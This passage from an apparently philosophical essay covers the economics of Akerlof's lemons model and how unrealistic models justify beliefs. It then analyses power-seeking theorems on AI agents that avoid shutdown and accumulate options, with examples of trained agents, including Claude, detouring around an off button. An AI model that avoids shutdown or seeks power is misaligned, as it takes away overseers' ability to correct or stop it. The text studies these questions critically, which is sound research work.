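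A buyer who expected a random car from the whole stock would pay 1.5. At that price, the owners of the best quarter of the cars keep them, and the rest average 0.75, so they are worth 1.125 to the buyer. At 1.125, more owners withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth about 0.84 to the buyer. The price falls by a quarter each round and approaches zero.

Each sale would create a gain of *x*/2, which is half a unit for the average car. With *N* cars and buyers who can afford them all, *N*/2 units of value go unrealised. The model is therefore a counterexample to the belief that gains from trade ensure a market.

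Akerlof also considers the case where both sides have the same information. If owners knew as little as buyers, they would sell a car of unknown quality for anything above 1, buyers would pay up to 1.5, and the market would work. The market in his model therefore fails because sellers are assumed to know more than buyers, not because quality is uncertain.

The result also depends on the numbers chosen. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners do, every car could sell. Every car could also sell if the worst car had a quality of two-thirds instead of 0, because at a price of 2 the average car would then be worth exactly 2 to a buyer. If the worst car has a quality of 0.2, a smaller market survives at a price of 0.6, where only cars below that quality sell. A complete collapse requires some nearly worthless cars, but the tendency for better cars to stay off the market is much less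 sensitive to the numbers.

### Lemons among real vehicles

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded Akerlof a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, judged the article probably the most important contribution to its field. But people buy and sell many used cars, so the extreme result does not describe the real used-car market. Akerlof wrote that he chose the used-car example because it was concrete and easy to understand, "rather than for its importance or realism".

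Hendel and Lizzeri's *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets* adds a market for new cars, which Akerlof's example leaves out, and lets consumers choose whether to buy new or used. In their model the used market never shuts down, and trade can be substantial even when sellers know far more than buyers, because people who like driving new cars have a reason to sell good old ones.

The weaker prediction is that the vehicles people sell are worse than the ones they keep, which economists call adverse selection. Eric Bond tested this in 1982 using data on pickup trucks from an American government survey. He found that trucks bought used needed maintenance no more often than trucks of similar age and mileage bought new. Pratt and Hoffer contested his test in *Test of the Lemons Model* (1984).

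Genesove (1993), in *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market*, looked at prices instead. Dealers can sell a trade-in from their own lot or send it to a wholesale auction. If they know which cars are bad, a dealer who sends only a few will send the worst, while one who sends most of them will also send many good ones. Dealers who also sell new cars send a different share of their trade-ins to auction than used-car dealers do, so the type that sends a larger share should get higher prices there for comparable cars. Genesove collected prices at one auction in the summer of 1989 and surveyed dealers within 150 miles that autumn. He found at most weak evidence of the predicted price difference.

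Later studies with more data did not all agree. Marginal Revolution's *Adverse selection is overrated* (2006) quotes a working paper based on one million dealer sales and trade-ins. The paper's method relies on the fact that cars should lose value faster under adverse selection, and also under efficient sorting, in which cars pass over time to people who care less about quality. The two effects together therefore set an upper limit on adverse selection, and the paper's estimate of that limit was close to zero.

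By contrast, Emons and Sheldon, in *The Market for Used Cars*, found support for the model in records of all the 1985 cars registered in the Swiss canton of Basle-City between 1985 and 1991, although the problem did not appear to be widespread. They tested both the assumption that buyers know less than sellers about a car's quality and the prediction that traded cars are worse. Confirming the prediction alone would not be enough to confirm Akerlof's explanation, because buyers might know they are getting a worse car and accept it at a low price.

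*Durables and Lemons*, a study of Danish ownership records, estimates that private information lowers the price of a car sold in its first year of ownership by 12%, and that this discount then shrinks sharply. The estimate comes from a model that assumes Akerlof's mechanism, so it measures how large the effect would be but doesn't independently test whether it exists. The sharp fall in the discount may explain why the earlier results were so weak, since most of those tests used vehicles well over a year old.

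A finding that dealers' used cars are no worse than average would also be hard to interpret. Sellers may have no useful private knowledge, or they may have it and be unable to profit from it. Akerlof expected guarantees and brand names to arise in response to the problem, and the working paper on dealers suggests that concern for reputation might limit it. Evidence to distinguish the two explanations therefore has to come from sales by sellers who give no guarantee and have no reputation to lose, since the explanations make different predictions about them. Under either explanation, the belief that gains from trade ensure a market would still be false, because Akerlof refuted it with arithmetic, without any data on cars.

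## How an unrealistic model can teach anything about the world

Schelling and Akerlof each used a model of an imaginary place to refute a general belief. Economists also treat the two models as evidence about real cities and markets, although no city is a board of squares and people do trade used cars. A model's target system is the real thing the modeller wants to learn about. Philosophers disagree about whether and how a model that differs so much from its target can justify changing our beliefs about that target.

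### From a checkerboard to Cleveland

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden finds the same reasoning in both papers. In each model, some cause *F* (mild preferences, or sellers who know more than buyers) produces a regularity *R* (segregation, or bad cars driving out good ones). Readers can draw three kinds of inference from this about the real world. If they observe both *F* and *R*, they can explain *R* as the effect of *F*. If they observe only *F*, they can predict *R*. If they observe only *R*, they can infer that *F* caused it, which philosophers call abduction.

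None of these inferences is deductively valid. Schelling's model shows what mild preferences do when people come in two kinds, live on squares and move to the nearest acceptable vacancy, but a claim about cities has to hold for the layouts and habits of real cities. Writing every assumption into the claim would close the gap, but the claim would then cover only checkerboard cities whose residents follow Schelling's rules. As Sugden points out, it would be a theorem again rather than an empirical claim.

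John Stuart Mill would have closed the gap between model and world by assuming that social causes add up like physical forces, each making the same contribution whatever else is present. Sugden sees no good reason to believe this, and the segregation models contain a counterexample. In the two-neighbourhood model that van de Rijt and colleagues solved, the same linear preference produces segregation only when β is above 2.

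Modellers more often test whether a result is robust, for instance by replacing Schelling's squares with triangles or hexagons. Sugden approves of these tests but thinks they cannot be enough, because they compare models only with other models. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, reply that he takes too literally the idea that a model stands in for reality. They treat modelling as inference from assumptions to conclusions, and robustness tests as checks on how reliable the inference is. This seems right but incomplete. If segregation appears on every layout anyone tries, it matters much less that real cities are not grids. But the tests do not protect against a false assumption that all the variants share.

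Sugden's own solution starts from ordinary induction. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland, presumably because similar forces operate there. Sugden proposes that we treat the checkerboard as one more city, an imaginary one that could be real rather than a real one with the complications taken out. The more credible it is, the more confidently we may infer from it. He compares it to the fruit flies that biologists use to study evolution, which share some basic mechanisms with humans without being simplified humans.

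He uses "credibility" to mean roughly what makes a realistic novel convincing. Readers accept arbitrary details, such as a hero called Frank who is 48 and lives in Ipswich, but they complain when Frank acts out of character. Similarly, Akerlof may assume that buyers value every car at exactly one and a half times what its owner does. But if a model's agents are perfectly rational in one place and follow crude rules of thumb in another, readers will suspect that the modeller chose the assumptions to get the result. The assumptions must also fit what we know about causes in the real world.

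So for Sugden, a model with no real counterpart can justify beliefs about what actually happens. He admits that he cannot justify the inductive step, adding that nobody has really succeeded in justifying induction of any kind. A credible world can also mislead us about how far to generalise. Sugden thinks Schelling's model gives some reason to believe that the extent of segregation does not depend on how strong people's preferences are. This is false even on Schelling's board, where he found only slight segregation when people wanted a third of their neighbours to be like themselves. If they wanted just one in eight, almost nobody would move, because with eight neighbours drawn at random from two equal groups, only one person in 256 has no neighbour of the same kind.

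The inference from shared effects to shared causes also needs more than credibility, since discrimination could have produced the same effect in Detroit.

### Sealing off a mechanism

The philosopher Uskali Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World*, compares models to laboratory experiments. Both exclude disturbances, the experimenter physically and the modeller by assumption. An astronomer can study the pull between the sun and one planet by setting the pull of all the other planets to zero. Schelling's board has no zoning, no collective action and no large differences in income or price, which leaves a single mechanism linking preferences to segregation. Mäki calls this isolation, and it gives false assumptions a purpose. Even an assumption that seems to add something unreal may serve to remove something. For example, when economists assume perfectly informed agents, they remove the search for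 information from the model.

Mäki calls a model built this way a surrogate system because the modeller examines it in place of the target to learn about the target indirectly. The model needs to resemble the target only in the respects that matter for the modeller's purpose. It doesn't matter that Schelling's residents are coins, but it does matter whether the mechanism on the board also operates in cities. A model can be a surrogate even if it turns out not to resemble the target in the relevant respects, as long as the modeller seriously asks whether it does. When modellers study a model for its own sake without asking this, Mäki calls it a substitute system, and he notes that critics have long accused economists of studying little else.

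Mäki considers his account compatible with Sugden's, but he draws a more modest conclusion about Schelling's model. The board isolates a possible mechanism, so it supports only an inference to a possible explanation. The mechanism may be conceivable given our general beliefs about people and societies, but it is plausible, in Mäki's sense, only if it is likely to be at work in the target. Showing that it is plausible requires evidence about particular cases, such as that from the Detroit surveys.

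Isolation also requires a model to idealise only the surroundings and leave the mechanism intact. Models often idealise the factors they are meant to isolate, according to Grüne-Yanoff, in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* (2013). The astronomer avoids this problem because gravity follows the same law in the calculation as in the sky. In the warehouse from the first section, the square cells and the absence of other workers belong to the surroundings. The mechanism is reward maximisation, which the theorem idealises by assuming that the agent finds the best policy exactly. The calculation therefore isolates what maximisation would do. But a trained system may not contain anything close enough to maximisation, as Rainbow showed when it never learned to press the button.

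### Learning without resemblance

Grüne-Yanoff goes further than Sugden or Mäki by denying that a model must resemble its target at all. In his view, someone learns from a model when it justifies a change in their confidence in a hypothesis about the world. Usually this works through resemblance. Engineers, for example, can learn about an aeroplane from a scale model in a wind tunnel because the model has the right proportions. But a minimal model, by Grüne-Yanoff's 2009 definition (quoted in Casini's *Not-so-minimal Models*), has no similarity to the world, is free of the constraints of natural law and isolates no real factor.

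Grüne-Yanoff argues that an unrealistic model can still undermine a claim that something is impossible or necessary. Anyone confident that only racist preferences could segregate a city ought to be less confident after seeing Schelling's checkerboard model.

Another of Grüne-Yanoff's examples is George Ainslie's model of self-control. Some psychologists think people discount hyperbolically, meaning that the value of a reward falls in inverse proportion to its delay. This would explain why we give in to temptations close at hand. But most addicts eventually overcome their addiction, and many researchers took such moderation as evidence against hyperbolic discounting. In Ainslie's model, people predict their own future choices, and these predictions feed back into their current choice and restrain them. Ainslie admits that nobody can test this process in a controlled experiment. Grüne-Yanoff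 concludes that we still learn from the model that moderation does not rule out hyperbolic discounting.

In *No Learning from Minimal Models*, Fumagalli (2015) objects that defenders of this view have not identified the features of minimal models that make learning possible. He argues that we learn nothing about a real target from a minimal model unless we add information or presuppositions about that target.

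Schelling's model seems to bear him out. Grüne-Yanoff wrote in 2009 that Schelling did not justify his agents' preferences by reference to the real world. In 2013 he made an exception for the wish not to be in a minority, which Schelling supports with examples from restaurants, clubs and classrooms. The exception matters because magnetic coins could have sorted themselves into the same pattern on the board, but that would not have changed anyone's mind about racism.

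One reply is that Fumagalli and Grüne-Yanoff mean different kinds of possibility. Grüne-Yanoff says he is mainly concerned with epistemic possibility, and he accepts that we learn from a model only in combination with what we already know. Fumagalli's demand is most compelling for objective possibility, since nobody can establish what real residents or real machines can do without information about them. On this reading, a minimal model can show that an explanation is compatible with our knowledge, but establishing that the target could really behave that way requires facts about the target.

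The reply removes much of the conflict, but whether epistemic possibility is enough depends on why someone held the belief. If someone believed that only a survival drive leads to shutdown avoidance because they could not imagine another reason for it, the warehouse calculation removes their ground for the belief. But someone else might believe it because they have studied how training shapes neural networks and found no other cause of this behaviour. The calculation involves no training, so it gives this person much less reason to change their mind.

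### Checking a verbal argument

Biologists use some unrealistic models in a way that largely avoids this dispute. *Not Just a Theory* (2014), by Maria Servedio and colleagues, describes proof-of-concept models, which test whether the conclusion of a verbal argument follows from its stated assumptions. Because such a model tests an argument, it does not have to resemble any particular organism. Schelling had a similar aim. In a 1978 passage quoted by Sugden, he says that simple demonstrations can sometimes discredit propositions beginning "It stands to reason that".

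The warehouse calculation shows that a robot can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if its reward includes no term for shutdown. The same model counts against the more alarming claim that any agent with a goal will disable its off switch if it can, because the detour does not increase the agent's expected reward when the tile rarely interrupts it.

A verbal argument that passes such a test may still have false assumptions, and its defenders and critics may disagree about whether the equations capture what the words meant.

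Sugden concludes that Schelling and Akerlof were doing more than this. Schelling describes how players at a baseball training camp choose cafeteria tables, and Akerlof discusses insurance and rural credit. Neither would have needed this material just to refute a general claim. In *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (2009), Sugden acknowledges that many modellers see their work as conceptual exploration, but maintains that the credible-worlds account captures significant aspects of scientific practice.

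### A menu of possible explanations

Casini sides with Sugden and argues that even minimal models can explain real phenomena. His main examples are two simulations of financial markets. In real markets, extreme price changes are more common than a bell curve would predict, and large changes tend to follow large changes. Standard theory, in which identical rational traders react to news, does not account for these patterns.

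Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi simulated a market with two main kinds of trader. Some bought when the price was below an asset's fundamental value and sold when it was above, while others followed the mood of the market. Traders switched between the groups, partly according to which was more profitable. The fundamental value changed at random, without clusters of large changes, but prices developed such clusters when the share of mood-followers passed a critical level. In the other simulation, by Brian Arthur and colleagues, each trader had 100 forecasting rules and acted on the most accurate of those that fit the current state of the market. This simulation reproduced the same features of real prices.

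Casini holds that such models can explain these features if they are externally valid, meaning their results carry over to real markets. But the two simulations work differently and match the same facts, so the match alone does not show whether real traders behave like Lux and Marchesi's or like Arthur's. It is better evidence for what the simulations share, a market of dissimilar traders whose behaviour feeds back on itself.

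Petri Ylikoski and Emrah Aydinonat argue in *Understanding with Theoretical Models* (2014) that a theoretical model adds an entry to a menu of possible explanations, and that researchers then need evidence about the case to choose between the entries. They also recommend looking at families of related models instead of judging each one alone.

A new possible explanation can justify a change of belief before any new data arrive. Someone who had divided all their confidence about segregation between strong prejudice and official discrimination has to move some of it to Schelling's mechanism after learning of it, though the model does not determine how much. Possible explanations for Claude's detour over the button include reward maximisation, a habit of pressing buttons, and exposure to the published puzzle during training. The theorem establishes reward maximisation as a possible explanation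 but does not make it more likely than the others.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013), in *Economic Models as Analogies*, give models a larger role. They regard a model as a "theoretical case" from which economists reason by analogy, and they put models on an equal footing with data and experiments as sources of knowledge. This seems too generous, because an invented case cannot show, as a real one does, that such things can happen in the world.

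Recent work increasingly treats possibility as a subject in its own right. Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, in *Modeling the Possible* (2025), blame its earlier neglect largely on the habit of treating models as representations of actual systems. Tarja Knuuttila instead sees a model as an artefact built to answer a question, which may well be about something that does not exist. Michela Massimi argues that scientists can learn what is objectively possible by imagining things within the limits set by physical laws. John Norton is more sceptical and would call something possible only if the evidence allows it. The editors say that it is still difficult to give even a partial overview of the field.

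Sjölin Wirling, in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, returns to resemblance, suggesting that a model can serve as an "epistemic counterpart" of a real system. If the model is relevantly similar to the target, we may conclude that what we observe in the model could also be true of the target. By this standard, A2C's behaviour in the warehouse is better evidence about trained machines than the theorem is, because A2C is itself a trained system that pressed the button. The relevance of this similarity is debatable, since a small network on a grid has little else in common with a modern language model.

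### How much a proof of possibility should change a belief

A short calculation shows how much a proof of possibility can matter. Let *M* stand for some kind of misbehaviour by a future system. Since an impossible event has a probability of zero,

Pr(*M*) = Pr(*M* | *M* is possible) × Pr(*M* is possible).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.7 chance that *M* is possible, and gives it a probability of 0.2 if it is. Their overall probability is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A proof that *M* is possible raises the 0.7 to 1, which raises the total by six percentage points to 0.20. If they had already been 99% sure that *M* was possible, the same proof would raise the total only from 0.198 to 0.20. Once they accept one proof, further proofs that *M* is possible can't raise the total in this way.

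When the question is whether something is mathematically possible, the answer is already fixed, and the 0.7 reflects only our limited ability to work it out. Grüne-Yanoff remarks that beings with unlimited cognitive powers would not need such models.

"Possible" must also mean the same thing throughout. A doubter's 0.7 is usually an estimate of whether training could produce such a system, but a theorem about optimal policies establishes something weaker. If the theorem raises the doubter's confidence that training could produce the system only from 0.7 to 0.75, the total rises from 0.14 to 0.15. To reach 0.20, the doubter would have to treat a proof about optimal policies as a proof about training.

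The calculation also simplifies by assuming that the proof leaves the conditional probability at 0.2. That assumption is wrong when the proof shows how easily the misbehaviour arises. A proof that needs only weak and common assumptions should raise the figure above 0.2, and one that needs a contrived set-up may lower it.

The second effect can even outweigh the gain from learning that *M* is possible. Suppose the doubter's 0.7 is split evenly between two cases. In the first, *M* arises easily and has a probability of 0.35. In the second, it arises only in rare conditions and has a probability of 0.05. The average is 0.2, as before. Researchers now search for an example and find only a contrived one, a result that is four times as likely in the second case as in the first. The doubter should then give the first case a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8. Their probability for *M* becomes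 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.11, which is lower than the 0.14 they started with, even though the proof that *M* is possible is valid.

A proof can also change what engineers do. If it shows how the misbehaviour arises, as the warehouse calculation does, they can take precautions such as putting a penalty on the button. If these precautions bring the conditional probability below 0.14, the proof lowers the overall probability for the doubter. For the person who was already 99% sure, the conditional probability only has to fall below 0.198.

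## The power-seeking theorems

The power-seeking theorems are the best-known attempt to prove that misbehaviour arises under weak and common assumptions. For a fixed environment, they establish how common it is, across reward functions, for the best policy to keep the agent running and its options open.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued informally that some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. For example, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computing resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Critics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun suspect that such stories attribute human drives to machines. The later paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* addresses this dispute by examining whether the structure of the environment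 alone could produce the tendency.

### A fork, a junction and three rooms

Suppose an agent can take one of two paths. One leads to a state called Off, where the agent stays for good. The other leads to a junction, where the agent can enter room A, B or C and stay there for good. Every state has a reward, which the agent collects at each step it spends there.

The theorems describe a policy by its visit distribution, which records how much time the policy spends in each state after discounting. For a policy π that starts in state *s*,

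**f**<sup>π,*s*</sup>(γ) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*</sup> E[**e**<sub>*t*</sub>],

where **e**<sub>*t*</sub> is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step *t* and a 0 for every other state. With γ = 0.9, an agent that switches itself off has one visit to the fork and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 visits to Off. An agent that goes to room A has one visit to the fork, 0.9 to the junction and 8.1 to the room. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding up gives the value of the policy. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore contains everything the agent can achieve from there, and Turner and colleagues treat this set as the agent's options. It has one member at Off, three at the junction and four at the fork.

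They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If goals are reward functions, a natural measure is the most that any policy can earn from a state, averaged over reward functions drawn from some distribution *D*. Two corrections are necessary. The agent cannot influence the reward of the state it is already in, so that reward has to come out. The total also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so it needs rescaling. Writing *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ) for the most that any policy can earn under reward function *R*, this gives

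POWER<sub>*D*</sub>(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E<sub>*R*~*D*</sub>[*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

The capitals distinguish the defined quantity from the ordinary word. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At Off, the agent gets only Off's reward, which averages ½, so its POWER is ½. At the junction, it can pick the highest of three rewards, which averages ¾, so its POWER is ¾. The agent therefore seeks more POWER by carrying on than by switching off. Once it enters a room, its POWER falls to ½ because it no longer has a choice.

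An optimal agent doesn't always take the action that leads to more POWER. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where, with the same evenly spread rewards, one action leads to a POWER of ¾ and another to ⅔, but the first is optimal with a probability of only ⅓ because the more powerful position is a detour for most reward functions. POWER also counts anything that some policy could achieve, even if the agent wouldn't find that policy. By that standard, anyone choosing a lottery ticket has the power to win, because one of the tickets is the winning one. An appendix therefore offers a variant that counts only the policies the agent would come up with.

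### What "most" means

POWER depends on the distribution *D*. If *D* contains only the reward function that assigns 1 to Off and 0 to every other state, Off has the most POWER and switching off is optimal. To get a result that does not depend on one choice of *D*, Turner and colleagues keep the list of reward values and change which state gets which value. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all these reassignments.

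Suppose the four final states are assigned rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the fork and the junction give no reward. There are 24 possible assignments. Off gets the highest reward in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future therefore switches itself off for six of the 24 reward functions.

Swapping rewards explains the result without listing all 24 assignments. One assignment that favours Off gives it 4 and gives the rooms 3, 2 and 1. Swapping Off's reward with room A's makes A the best place to be, and the same works for B and C. Each of the six assignments that favour Off therefore yields three that favour a room, and these 18 are all different.

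The formal definition of "most" compares counts of this kind. For two quantities *f* and *g*, such as the probabilities that carrying on and switching off are optimal, *f* is at least *g* for most reward functions if in every orbit

(number of members with *f* > *g*) ≥ (number of members with *f* < *g*).

This definition is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because equal counts satisfy it. For example, if every state has the same reward, the orbit has a single member and the agent is indifferent. Turner and colleagues give further conditions under which the opposite inequality fails, so that at least one orbit has a strict majority. They state the definition for distributions over reward functions, which include a single known reward function as a special case.

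Comparing counts within each orbit avoids having to decide how common one list of values is relative to another. But it still weights every member of an orbit equally, and the paper notes in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others in practice.

The theorems extend the swap to larger environments. If the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, the first action tends to be optimal. One version holds for every discount factor but requires the paths to match step by step. They don't match in the example, because a room is two steps from the fork and Off is one. With γ = 0.6, a room with a reward of 4 is worth the same as Off with a reward of 2.4, so the agent switches off whenever Off has a reward of 3 or 4. This happens in 12 of the 24 cases. Once γ is above 0.75, the number falls back to six.

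The main result about shutdown is that agents that maximise average reward, for which delay does not matter, tend not to end up in any one given final state if they can reach others. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that keeps the maze and the ghosts but replaces the usual score with an arbitrary reward function. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost catches him and he stays in a single "game over" state, while other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

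All these numbers count goals, so they do not mean that there is a 75% chance of training an agent that avoids Off. Engineers do not assign rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that the paper's results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else.

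### Doing without optimality

Real agents are rarely optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the argument requires only the swap, not optimality. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and makes a choice. It is retargetable from outcome set *X* to outcome set *Y* if permuting the setting turns every case where it favours *X* into one where it favours *Y*. If *n* different permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit the settings that favour *Y* outnumber those that favour *X* by at least *n* to 1.

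In the example, *n* is 3, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6. An agent that chose the lowest reward would also avoid Off in 18 of the 24 cases. The theorem does not apply to an agent that switches itself off regardless of its reward function, because no permutation changes its choice.

Retargetability thus replaces optimality as the key assumption, and whether a training method is retargetable is an empirical question. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, whatever values the treasures are given. A better algorithm might be able to explore the next three rooms, so it could either stay in the first room for a key or leave to get a sword. If it stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two values makes it leave.

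Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, because a useful training method has to work for many tasks. This is plausible, but it is only partly bad news, because engineers who can use a method to train toward many goals can also use it to train toward a safe one, if they know how to specify it.

In the same game, the result depends heavily on what one permutes. Suppose the agent dies unless its first action is to climb down a ladder, and it has four other actions to choose from. If rewards attach to first actions, the settings that favour one of the other four outnumber those that favour the ladder by at least four to one, so the agent dies under most settings. If rewards attach to what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, a living agent can reach far more screens than a dead one, so most settings favour the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli find the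 first kind of retargetability less concerning but also less useful in practice. To apply the theorem to a trained system, one has to know which kind of retargetability it has.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar apply the retargetability theorem to the goals that an agent might learn. They count the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set. Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin lay at the end of every training level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were both compatible with training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

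Their proof reshuffles the rewards of states that the agent never met in training, as described in the first section. If the agent can reach and keep returning to *n* such states, and it discounts the future little enough, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals compatible with training in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown. This share is a probability only if training picks among those goals at random.

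How often shutdown is optimal depends heavily on their assumption that rewards are never negative. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it collects a room's reward for as long as it stays. With γ = 0.9, staying in a room forever is worth ten times the room's reward. If there are three rooms and all rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for only one reward function in 4,000. If they are drawn between −1 and 0 instead, shutdown is best for about 86% of reward functions, because the agent receives a room's penalty repeatedly but the shutdown penalty only once.

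The result therefore reverses when the range of rewards shifts down by one. This cannot happen in Turner and colleagues' version, where Off gives a reward at every step, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't affect the result. Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion requires a goal with a meaningful zero, and it's far from obvious what zero would mean for a goal learned by a neural network.

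### Whether every position has a rank

All these results concern particular kinds of environment and reward. In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes much less and examines what instrumental rationality implies when we know almost nothing about what an agent wants. According to Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Gallow's results then support only three tendencies: to preserve options, to preserve one's current goals, and to leave less of the future to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with. Thorstad concludes that such weak assumptions can't support strong conclusions about how an agent will behave.

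Christian Tarsney reaches a more favourable conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). His agents move through a finite decision tree with at least three possible outcomes and maximise the expected utility of the outcome. To represent ignorance of their goals, he draws the utility function from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function and gives total indifference zero probability.

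He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, and some ranking puts one above the other. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if a random agent is more likely to choose the higher position, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution that meets his requirements.

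Tarsney measures a position by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent can bring about from it. The strength of the convergence depends on how he compares these lotteries.

| What the more powerful position offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| All the other position's lotteries, and more | Above ½ |
| All of them, with room to improve in every direction | 1 |
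| A relabelled copy of them, and more | At least ½ |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve in every direction | Above ½ |

If we idealise a little, survival always meets the condition in the first row, and it typically meets the stronger one in the second. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available. A surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can usually improve on that lottery in every direction. The fork is a less favourable case because an agent that carries on to the junction can never reach Off. Only the third row then applies, and the general result guarantees only even odds.

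Most real choices similarly close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover all such choices and still be convergent. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the others with probability ⅓. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, leaving the others at ⅙ each. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and ⅚ from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and three at 0, gets ⅓ from the first and ½ from the second. These results are the same whichever outcomes the agent values at 1. Which position a random agent prefers therefore depends on which sort of goal is more common, and we can't determine that if we know nothing about the agent's goals.

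Tarsney thinks we can better predict power-seeking in agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected utility maximiser cannot be in a better position than this, whatever it wants. Expected utility also changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. The theorems are much less informative about a world full of rivals, where even the strongest cannot hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking power is risky.

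This makes the agent's circumstances matter as well as its goals, which seems right. But even absolute power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends who are ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but each would accept any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the pizza. A power-seeking agent has a reason to disempower others when they want different things and will not give way.

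### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad (2026) makes three objections to using the theorems in arguments that AI will disempower humanity, though he does not dispute the mathematics. The first, which he calls premise shifting, is that those arguments need agents that seek power to a catastrophic degree, while the theorems are about preserving options and avoiding shutdown. Shutdown avoidance would explain why people could not stop an agent already intent on taking over, but not why it would want to. An agent can also seek POWER for a benign purpose, such as saving the whales.

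Tarsney's result about near-absolute power supplies part of the missing step, but only for agents that have a real chance of gaining such power and whose final goals conflict with ours. One can also reply that shutdown avoidance matters even without a takeover, because operators rely on the off switch to deal with ordinary faults. This seems a good defence of the theorems' relevance to safety, but anyone who makes it concedes Thorstad's point about catastrophe. The step from preserving options to seizing resources is still a conjecture, as Turner and colleagues said.

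Thorstad's second objection, threat durability, is that engineers could remove the supposed danger too easily. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large region that the agent can never leave, where every state is one step from every other and represents something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the example is adapted by keeping the three rooms and replacing Off with ten harmless final states, there are 13 equally likely places for the highest reward, 10 of them in Dreamland. The share of assignments that favour the harmless option rises from 25% to about 77%, although the agent is no more useful or dangerous in Dreamland than it was at Off.

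If defenders of the theorems accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, engineers have an easy remedy. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and value them similarly, Thorstad asks why they trusted a count of states in the first place.

The best reply is to accept that the count should not be over states, because goals concern features of the world. An agent that wants parcels delivered has no reason to prefer one sheep to another. If all ten dream states must share one reward, there are again four values to assign, and the harmless option wins in 6 cases out of 24. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem allows this, because it requires every permuted setting to stay within an allowed set. But the three rooms might also differ only in ways the agent does not care about. They would then share one reward too, and the harmless option would win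 in half the cases. The result therefore depends on how many differences matter to the agent, which is a fact about the goals that training produces and can't be derived from a theorem about permutations.

The third challenge, motivational inertness, is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Thorstad describes an agent that values being shut down at 3 and nothing else above 2. Most permutations of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but we can infer little from this about what the agent will do, or whether the agent could easily have turned out differently. The old lady example in the first section illustrates the same point about people.

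One reply comes from Krakovna and Kramar's work, which implies that in unfamiliar surroundings the permuted goals are ones the agent may actually have learned. Tarsney also replies that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. That is true, but a symmetrical count supports a 50% estimate only for someone who knows nothing about how the agent was built, and its developers would know a good deal.

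The count does show how strongly training has to favour shutdown. Suppose each of the six assignments that favour Off is *w* times as likely as each of the other 18. The agent then switches off with probability *w*/(*w* + 3), so *w* must be 27 to make this 90%. With 1,000 rooms instead of three, *w* would have to be 9,000. Ratios this large show that something has to select for safe behaviour, and Thorstad's examples suggest that moral learning could do so. They don't prove that safe behaviour is difficult to produce, since training routinely finds behaviour that is far rarer among all possible policies, such as competent chess.

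### The spherical cow

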